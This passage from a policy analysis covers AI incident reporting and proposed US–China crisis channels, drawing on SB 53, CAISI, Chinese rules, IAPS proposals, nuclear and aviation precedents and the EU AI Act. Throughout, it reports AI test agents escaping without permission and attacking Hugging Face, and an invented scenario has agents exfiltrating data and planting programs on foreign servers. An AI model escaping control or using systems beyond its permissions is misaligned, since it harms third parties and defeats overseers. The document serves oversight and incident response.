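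SB 53 offers one way around the problem by letting California's emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead of reporting to California. Congress would not necessarily have to pass anything, because a federal agency could publish suitable guidance. A developer that opted in and then ignored that guidance would be breaking California law.

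Companies can also report directly to the federal government, and CAISI is the obvious place to start. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release for testing and joint safety research. The agreements help in an emergency mainly because the company's engineers and the government's already know one another. A tester who had already examined a model could also understand an incomplete report about it much faster than a duty officer in Sacramento. But testing a model would not alert CAISI to an accident on the developer's own network, and because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer could decide not to mention one.

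An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the July attack, according to KQED. The statement did not name the authorities or give a date, so it is unclear whether anyone responsible for relations with another country heard about the attack before the public did.

### Reporting inside China

Chinese developers answer to a national government that has planned explicitly for AI emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a danger that calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China should build early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

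In September 2025, a national standards committee known as TC260 turned this into guidelines for companies. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Under the guidelines, a company should monitor its models' inputs and outputs continuously, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review its response afterwards.

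The binding duties are older and mostly concern content. The Future of Life Institute summarises two sets of rules that apply to developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that finds unlawful AI-generated content must remove it, correct the model where necessary and report to the "relevant authorities". It must also report users who misuse the service. The rules on synthetic media require a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and other competent departments. These duties give companies practice in contacting officials, but they suit incidents such as a forged video of a politician much better than incidents such as an AI agent escaping from a test.

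An escaped agent that broke into other systems might instead fall under China's rules on cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's reporting measures, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours, compared with California's 15 days. However, the rules cover damage to networks and data, so a developer that contained a misbehaving model before it did such damage might see nothing to report.

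In China, several bodies could each hold part of the information about an AI incident. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. A vulnerability database under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that attackers could take it over, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the September talks, does not head any of these bodies. China does not have the split between state and federal authorities, but information about an AI incident would still have to pass from technical regulators to the officials who talk to Washington.

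Some companies may have better emergency contacts than the law requires. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had a written emergency plan, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It also reported round-the-clock arrangements and contacts with the relevant government agencies for particular kinds of risk, such as biological or cyber threats. This account is self-reported, but it is more specific about contact with the government than OpenAI's answer to the same survey. Zhang and colleagues call Chinese preparedness underdeveloped and suggest dedicated channels between developers and authorities as one way to strengthen it.

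*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report written mainly by Chinese researchers, examined public information on 24 countries. It found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses, and that gaps were particularly evident in the exchange of risk information across borders.

### A federal regime with someone always on call

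Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed replacing this kind of patchwork in the United States with a single federal system. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" with claims about what the model could not do and the evidence for each. One claim might be that the model cannot help an ordinary programmer attack a power grid. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt.

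The developer would then have to notify a federal agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. Both sides would have designated contacts, with a telephone line or monitored inbox open around the clock. The first notice would briefly describe what led to the incident, its effects and the company's response. The agency could coordinate an emergency response with other agencies and businesses. Afterwards it could investigate, with access to the model and the company's documents, and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness it found.

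Ortega modelled this on sectors where an accident could kill thousands. American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board "immediately". Both sectors also report failures that have hurt nobody. In 2024 a nuclear operator notified the regulator because a secondary containment facility had been out of service for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. Governments can do a great deal when they get the facts quickly. By Ortega's account, the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace on 11 September 2001 within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center.

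The comparison with nuclear reactors is strongest on near misses. A reactor operator reports a broken safety system by phone because the failure is on a list, without having to decide whether it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. With a comparable list, OpenAI would have had to report in June that its agents had reached the internet without permission, whatever its lawyers thought about deception.

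The comparison with aviation and nuclear reporting is weaker on discovery. A plane crash is hard to miss, and a reactor's instruments are built to show when a safety system fails. OpenAI, however, took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to connect it with its own test, and a 24-hour reporting deadline starts only at discovery. If a rule with that deadline had covered only the attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on 21 July, the same day it made the attack public.

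The proposal also has limits that matter more now than when Ortega wrote it. It covers models after public release, but an unreleased model carried out most of the July attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal models too. It is still unclear how the system would apply to models that anyone can download. Developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each one creates something to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review the cases to prevent this.

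A single federal agency that received every report and had staff on duty at all hours to read it would help communication between states the most. The Treasury or the State Department could post an officer there, or at least agree with the agency on which reports justify waking an officer. Ortega's proposal is domestic and does not include this step, but adding it would take little work compared with building the rest.

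### When the company holds information back

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant. AI developers have no such inspectors, so a government that suspects a company of withholding something has to find out largely from the company's employees and from outsiders the company has let in.

SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and California may forward their reports to Washington just as it may forward a developer's. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising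 from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who runs the company's networks might therefore not qualify, even if they were the first to notice an escaped agent. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that late amendments had reduced the number of people eligible and weakened their safeguards. Illinois will add its own whistleblower protections and confidential channels for employees in January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

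Outside evaluators can find what a company has missed or would rather not publish, as METR and Redwood Research did after the July attack. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of safety practices. An auditor can discover that a company's monitoring is poor, but is unlikely to be visiting during an emergency. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to expand evaluators' access.

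Within weeks, that promise became part of a dispute. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company.

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about whether humans could still monitor the company's new Astra model. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict evaluators' access, and said it had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

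Each had received a different explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but had told him so only verbally and without details. "Talking to METR was my job," he said (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting work and had later asked the IT department to remove it, without success.

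OpenAI gave a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR, as reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

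The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not described the specific violations, and the three can report only what the company told them. A developer needs rules about who may share details of an unreleased model, since a careless disclosure could help a rival or an attacker. But staff who work with evaluators have to discuss sensitive matters every day, and if they do not know what they may share, it is safest for them to say less. That would make the evaluators less effective even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal.

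California's whistleblower protection might not have helped Korbak or Balesni, because it covers reports to the Attorney General and to federal authorities, and METR is a private nonprofit.

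## How a government turns a company's report into a message to another state

Suppose a developer's report reaches an official in Washington who realises that people in China are at risk. The government then has to check the report, remove whatever it does not want Beijing to know, and decide whether to send a message. If it goes ahead, officials must draft the message, deliver it, answer questions about it and correct it as they learn more. Each of these steps can delay the message or change its meaning, and the September agreement between Washington and Beijing does not describe any of them.

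### Where delay and distortion enter

Checking a report would probably fall to CAISI, which has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). But CAISI can only ask a company for logs, not demand them. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. After that, its staff may hesitate to endorse a message that embarrasses a leading company or the administration.

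The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes a closed meeting on AI incidents of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025. It warns that transparency rules assume regulators can interpret what developers disclose and have the legal power to act on it, and that this assumption rarely holds. An agency that cannot interpret a company's logs has to repeat the company's interpretation. In July 2026, that would have meant passing on OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents acted as they did, which outside investigators later disputed.

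Before the report leaves the country, the company and the intelligence agencies will want to remove details from it. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) suggests limits for routine talks on testing. Neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. The same limits make sense in an emergency, but officials can easily remove too much. If AI agents are spreading through a flaw in common software, a message that leaves out the flaw does little to help the recipient stop them. The National Security Agency (NSA) might still prefer to keep the flaw secret, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones.

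The decision to notify the other state would probably delay a message more than any other step. Asia Society lists five things a government needs to handle frontier AI: technical evaluation, national-security review, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomacy and political authority. No American agency has all five, and the agencies that understand the models best tend to have the least power. The Treasury leads the talks with Beijing, but Bessent has a small staff and his department does not usually handle AI. If the NSA wanted to wait and CAISI wanted to warn, it is unclear who below the president could decide.

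Drafting should be quick if the two governments have already agreed on a form. Chatham House recommends preparing agreements before a crisis because leaders will have no time to negotiate from scratch, and the same reasoning applies to a one-page notice. A good form would separate what the sender has confirmed from what it suspects, since a lawyer shortening a sentence or an interpreter translating it can easily lose that distinction. The White House's term "super intelligence" could also mislead, because a Chinese duty officer might take it to mean something much worse than a misbehaving coding agent.

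The existing lines between Washington and Beijing are poorly suited to urgent messages. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that a call on the telephone link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice. They add that American calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China generally suspends contact during a crisis and negotiates about better contact afterwards, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The hotline itself came out of talks that began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline*, Lucy Luo of the Carnegie Endowment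 argues that a new line should address the shortcomings of the earlier ones and adapt to the demands of frontier AI.

The recipient of a message will have questions. China's Foreign Ministry has little technical expertise, so it would pass the message to other bodies and send their questions back. An American diplomat would have to take those questions to CAISI, which would have to ask the company. Each question might pass through four offices before reaching an engineer, and the answer would have to come back the same way. Meanwhile the facts would change, as they did for more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

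Some incidents would leave little time to verify a company's report. American and Chinese security experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The government would have to send its first message before it had verified much, and state plainly what it did not know.

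### The IAPS proposals

Elmgren and Koh proposed a narrow channel for incidents after the May summit in Beijing, before the two governments had agreed on one. It would cover events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. It would exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. Notices would be voluntary and factual.

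On the American side, the State Department would lead, and CAISI would support it and bring its contacts with developers. The department already runs the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices about missiles and other weapons with Moscow, so it has staff experienced in this work. A diplomat directs the US centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI version with a deputy from CAISI.

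The Chinese side would pair the Foreign Ministry with the internet regulator, the CAC, which also reviews AI models before release. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the CAC lead, so that notices would reach technical staff without first going up the political chain. Asia Society's account of Chinese politics gives another reason to involve the CAC. Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, holds a post on the party commission above it, so the CAC's warnings probably reach the top quickly. The Foreign Ministry lacks the rank to give orders to the security services, the army or the economic planners.

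The proposal's most distinctive feature is a ban on attribution. The channel would handle malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by groups that do not work for a state. Clearly hostile acts that one government blames on the other would be handled elsewhere. The ban would keep accusations out of the channel, since they are probably the quickest way to make one side stop answering. It would also let a government send a notice before anyone knows who is responsible.

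The ban on attribution needs a careful definition, though. A useful warning in July would have had to say that the agents belonged to an American company, which is attribution in the ordinary sense. A workable rule would forbid each government from using the channel to blame the other but let it identify its own country's companies and systems.

Elmgren and Koh acknowledge the risk that Beijing would seek concessions in return for taking part, as it has over earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened, and they see signs of this in the American reaction to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model and in Xi's warnings about loss of control. A Fudan University scholar quoted in the AI Safety in China newsletter also supports mutual reporting of safety incidents, but insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept being "folded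 passively" into American rules. A voluntary channel at least avoids that objection, since it gives neither side a way to compel the other.

In this first design, companies are not on the line themselves, and their information reaches Beijing only through CAISI. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped, but argue that both governments should build the channel now because mature reporting systems might take too long to develop. That seems right, as long as nobody assumes that governments with an open line are well informed.

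*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, would involve companies more directly. It recommends a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. The two countries would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, which should include industry representatives alongside technical officials and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world.

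Shared definitions would be hard to agree on. China sees AI as a danger to party rule as well as to international security, as Lonergan notes, so Chinese officials might expect a warning about a wave of AI-generated political content that Americans would not regard as an incident. Industry representatives could help with more technical questions, such as what counts as losing control of an agent and which records an investigator would need. They would also get to know their counterparts before an emergency. But officials would still run the dialogue, so a seat in a subgroup would not amount to a direct line.

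Singer, who works at Carnegie and organises Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts, argues for involving developers more generally because they know their products best. They can keep the conversation focused on real risks and warn officials when a proposed exchange would give away intellectual property. He adds that governments should keep the companies' own interests in mind. A developer might push for a definition of "incident" that excludes its own most recent embarrassing failure, or describe a fact as a national secret because disclosing it would hurt its business. CAISI should therefore hear from several developers and from outside evaluators before it adopts any one company's view of what Beijing may be told.

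The history of official talks supports giving technical experts a larger role. The first US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, made little progress. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. But Asia Society says that generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council ran the American side, without the institutions that understood the models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts, which would be sensible on either account.

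### Which incidents deserve a message

If a government notified other states of every odd test result, they would soon stop reading its notices. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) provides a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding how to handle an incident, which leads to one of three results. "Escalate" means that the incident requires international coordination, "alert" means that other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

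The framework does not assign anyone to apply the criteria, so the last column below is an estimate of who could answer each question soonest.

| Criterion | Question | Who could probably answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI causation | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Developer or victim |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? | Home government |
| Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? | Developer |
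| Pattern | Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? | An agency that hears from several companies |
| Harm | Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind? | Victims and their governments |
| Cross-border spread | Does containing it require other countries? | Cloud providers and governments |
| Irreversible harm | Could permanent damage in one country affect others? | Governments of the affected countries |
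| Near miss | Did it expose a failure that could recur elsewhere? | Developer |

The immediate triggers matter most for a crisis channel because they apply even if no one has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even one case of smallpox. Under the criteria, OpenAI's loss of control over some of its agents would have called for escalation by 7 July, several days before the agents reached Hugging Face.

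Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, altering details of some to see when the result changed. The result was "escalate" for the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. It was only "alert" for a case in which an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. It worked less well for harm that builds up slowly across many users, but that matters less here because an emergency line would not handle such harm. Ten cases is a small sample, and the researchers concede that other assessors might judge some of them differently.

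They chose to leave out intent. Officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and the health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This supports the IAPS view that a first notice should not wait for attribution.

Developers usually see a hazard first but have the least incentive to report it, a mismatch that Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry" and consider a reason for mandatory reporting. It would be best to divide the criteria between the developer and CAISI. The developer would check only the immediate triggers, which are mostly questions of fact about its own systems, and report as soon as one applies. CAISI could then work through the remaining criteria with information from cloud providers and other agencies. A result of "escalate" would go to the State Department or the Treasury as a recommendation, because diplomats also have to consider whether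 a warning could help an attacker.

Senator Cantwell's October plan would join the two stages in American policy. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), it combines a hotline to Beijing with federal safety standards, independent testing and the reporting of serious failures. The hotline would cover major malfunctions, loss of control and similar incidents that threaten either country's security. That threshold is vaguer than the eight criteria but easier for a duty officer to remember.

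### How nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity place the company

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, by which time Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law, Singapore). It would take effect thirty days after three states consented, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day (United Nations Treaty Series).

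Under the convention, the operator reports an accident to its own authorities, who notify other countries. The convention covers facilities that belong to a state or to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so a state cannot excuse its silence by saying that the operator was private. If radioactive material may cross a border in a way that matters for safety, the state must "forthwith" notify the countries that could be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

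Several details would suit an AI channel. A state must report the "assumed or established cause", so it doesn't have to wait until it is certain. It must send updates at suitable intervals until the emergency ends and, as far as practicable, respond promptly when an affected country asks for more information. It may send information in confidence. Every party names a contact point that is always available, and the agency keeps the list up to date.

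The comparison with nuclear accidents is weaker on incentives. Neighbours can measure radiation with their own instruments, so a government that hides a large nuclear accident will probably be caught, as Moscow was. An AI agent on a server in Shanghai may give no sign that it came from California. A treaty that relies on the home government to speak up would therefore be harder to police for AI, and that government would be more tempted to stay silent.

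Aviation gives the manufacturer a larger role. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, governs accident investigations. According to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, but the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and the country of its operator, may each appoint an accredited representative to take part. Once notified, those countries must promptly supply relevant information about the aircraft and crew, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a guide from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA.

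In an air accident investigation, a company can take part through advisers to its government's representative. ICAO's training material for its audits includes a question about whether a country has procedures for appointing advisers proposed by the operator or by the firms that designed and assembled the aircraft. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, says that one of its inspectors acts as the British representative abroad and that the advisers may come from the manufacturer. They take part as far as the representative needs them to. An engineer from a British manufacturer can therefore help a foreign investigation directly, while a British official remains responsible for the relationship with the country running it.

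After an AI incident, an OpenAI engineer could join a call with Chinese investigators as an adviser to an American official. The engineer could answer a technical question in a minute, without the question having to pass through four offices, and the official could stop any answer that would reveal secrets. The official could also challenge the engineer's answers, since the engineer has an employer to protect, just as an aircraft maker may prefer that investigators blame the pilot.

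Air investigators usually arrive after the danger has passed, but an AI company's engineer would be most useful as an adviser while agents were still active and the engineer's colleagues were trying to stop them. A crash also happens in one place, whereas an agent could run in Texas, attack a bank in Shanghai and leave a copy in Frankfurt, so the governments would have to agree in advance who leads. A sensible arrangement would have the home government send the first notice alone, as in the nuclear convention, and then bring in the company's engineer for the questions that follow, as in air investigations.

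Technical experts can also talk to one another without waiting for diplomats. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread within days to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Chatham House cites WannaCry as an example of how direct contact between experts can work outside national politics and normal diplomacy, and notes the central role of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in such responses. Marcus Hutchins, a private researcher, stopped much of the spread by registering a web address he had found in the malware's code. Defenders were able to share what to block during the seven months before the US government publicly blamed North Korea in December.

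WannaCry left a copy of itself on every infected machine, so anyone could study it. If an unreleased model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders can study its effects but not the model, so contact between experts would have to include the developer's staff. The new channel is also meant to connect states across a political divide, but Chatham House thinks rapid-response teams are most feasible among allies that already share intelligence.

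### When a state must answer for a private company

International law mostly gives a government's lawyers little reason to worry that a notice about a private company's accident will read as an admission of guilt. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. Courts often treat these articles as a statement of existing law.

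A state is responsible for a company's conduct if it has given the company governmental powers and the company is using them, if it instructs, directs or controls the conduct, or if it later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice has set a strict test for control. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law in several ways in its campaign against Nicaragua, but that financing, training and equipping the contra rebels did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. By the same reasoning, the US government would not be responsible for an escaped agent's attack merely because it had bought the developer's models or tested them before release. It would be responsible if one of its intelligence agencies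 had told the developer to carry out the attack.

A government does not adopt a company's conduct as its own merely by passing on the facts. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran because Iran's leaders had endorsed the militants' actions and kept the hostages there. A notice that an American company's agents caused the damage, that the government did not order it, and that the government is helping to stop it does not endorse or prolong what the agents did.

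Beijing might still doubt the distinction between US developers and their government. Asia Society observes that close cooperation between the two can strengthen a Chinese perception that the companies are becoming part of the national-security state. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, for classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. This access falls far short of legal control, but a Chinese official might reasonably ask what the government's testers knew.

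A state can also breach its own duty of due diligence, even when the company's conduct is not legally attributed to the state. This duty requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory when it knows, or ought to know, of the danger. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land across the border in Washington State.

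The Corfu Channel case is even more relevant to crisis messages. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible for the damage because Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. A government that knows an escaped agent is about to damage a foreign hospital would be in a similar position if it said nothing, whoever had built or released the agent.

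States disagree about how far the duty applies to harm done through computer networks. France and the Netherlands hold that it applies. The United States has not accepted a binding rule, although UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. If the duty applies, a company's report matters legally because a government that knows about the harm will find its silence hard to defend. Refusing to read reports would not reliably protect the government, since a court can also consider what officials should have known.

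### An invented example, hour by hour

The following case, including the developer Calder, is invented. In it, Washington and Beijing have adopted Elmgren and Koh's design, and Calder has a voluntary agreement with CAISI.

At hour 0, it is 2 p.m. on a Tuesday in January in Washington and 3 a.m. on Wednesday in Beijing. A Calder engineer notices that agents in a test of an unreleased model are sending data to machines the company does not own.

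In hour 1, Calder stops the test. Its logs show that the agents installed small programs on 40 outside servers, six of them with Chinese addresses. The programs are still running because they can call a downloadable model instead of Calder's.

In hour 2, Calder's incident lead calls a CAISI tester she has worked with before. The lead can describe how the agents got out but does not know what they are doing now.

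In hour 3, the tester gets the logs and asks Calder's cloud provider to compare them with its traffic records. The two sets match, but two of the six servers counted as Chinese turn out to be in Frankfurt, rented by a Chinese firm. CAISI corrects the count to four, and the State Department prepares a separate warning for Berlin.

In hour 4, the State Department's duty officer holds a conference call. Calder's lawyers want to delete the model's name and the description of the software flaw that the agents used. An intelligence official asks for a day to find out whether one of the servers, at a university in Hangzhou, is used for military research. Nobody on the call can overrule anyone else, and it takes 90 minutes to reach a deputy secretary who can. She keeps the description of the flaw, removes the model's name and refuses the extra day.

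At hour 6, 9 a.m. in Beijing, the notice goes to China's Foreign Ministry. It says that an American company's AI agents left a test without permission and installed programs on four servers in China, and that these programs may still be running. It lists the servers' addresses, describes the flaw and promises an update within six hours. CAISI's draft said that there was "no sign so far" that a person had directed the agents, but a lawyer has changed this to "no person directed the agents".

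By hour 7, the ministry has passed the notice to the CAC, whose engineers ask what the programs are doing, whether it is safe to switch off the servers, and how Washington can be sure after only seven hours that nobody directed the agents. The State Department sends the questions to CAISI, which sends them to Calder, where the only two engineers who can answer are trying to trace the other 34 servers.

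Beijing receives the answers in hour 9. The first two are that the programs are collecting passwords and that the servers' owners should copy the disks before disconnecting the machines. In answer to the third question, Washington withdraws its sentence and restores CAISI's wording. An engineer advising on the line could have dealt with all three questions in a few minutes.

At hour 11, the CAC reports that technicians have disconnected three of the servers and are still looking for the owner of the fourth. It also tells Calder that one program had been running since Sunday, two days before anyone at the company noticed. Calder searches its older logs and finds 23 more servers, three of them in Brazil.

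At hour 12, 2 a.m. in Washington, the State Department sends Beijing the promised update, with a new total of 63. The department has no AI channel with Brazil, so the duty officer looks up the Brazilian embassy's after-hours phone number.

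## Where companies already report directly to foreign authorities

In the invented example, Calder reported only to CAISI. A real American developer with customers in Europe might also have had to report to a European authority. Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, even if they are based in San Francisco. Lawyers dispute whether this requirement covers unreleased models like Calder's.

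### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The report should include possible corrective measures. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days.

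Reporting deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply, and OpenAI has signed all of it. Each reporting period starts when a provider becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and the reports go to authorities, not to the public.

| What happened | Deadline under the code |
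|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Someone died | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A report can still lead to an investigation. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). When these powers took effect,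 the unit responsible for them had 36 people, The Next Web reported.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company reports incidents. A warning can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then look for the cause and contain the damage, and the company checks whether any law requires a report. If so, it gathers information from the investigation and the repair work and sends the report within the deadline. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for EU compliance, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Formally, then, a European company reports to a European authority, even if the engineers who understand the incident are in California.

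### Models that never reached the market

An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the European think tank cep, Küsters argues that the attack therefore probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to models already on it. Küsters regards this as a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. In aviation, by contrast, accident investigators cover test flights as well as scheduled ones.

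One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, as MLex (2026) points out. An agent that attacks a live company is certainly acting in the real world, but its developer did not mean to test it there, so it is unclear how a court would read the provision. The other reply is that the second model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology firms, argues that OpenAI's duties to secure that model and report serious incidents applied regardless of the other model's status.

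In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems the most sensible reading of a text that fits the case poorly. Oddly, it means that the same attack on the same victim might have created no duty to report if OpenAI had run the test with only its research model. OpenAI's own framework does not settle the matter either, because it covers released models but covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

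GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* and several other accounts confirm that OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face. A company that is unsure whether it must report can report anyway. The uncertainty does the most damage when a company would rather stay silent, because its lawyers can then reasonably argue that it doesn't have to report.

### The German wiki

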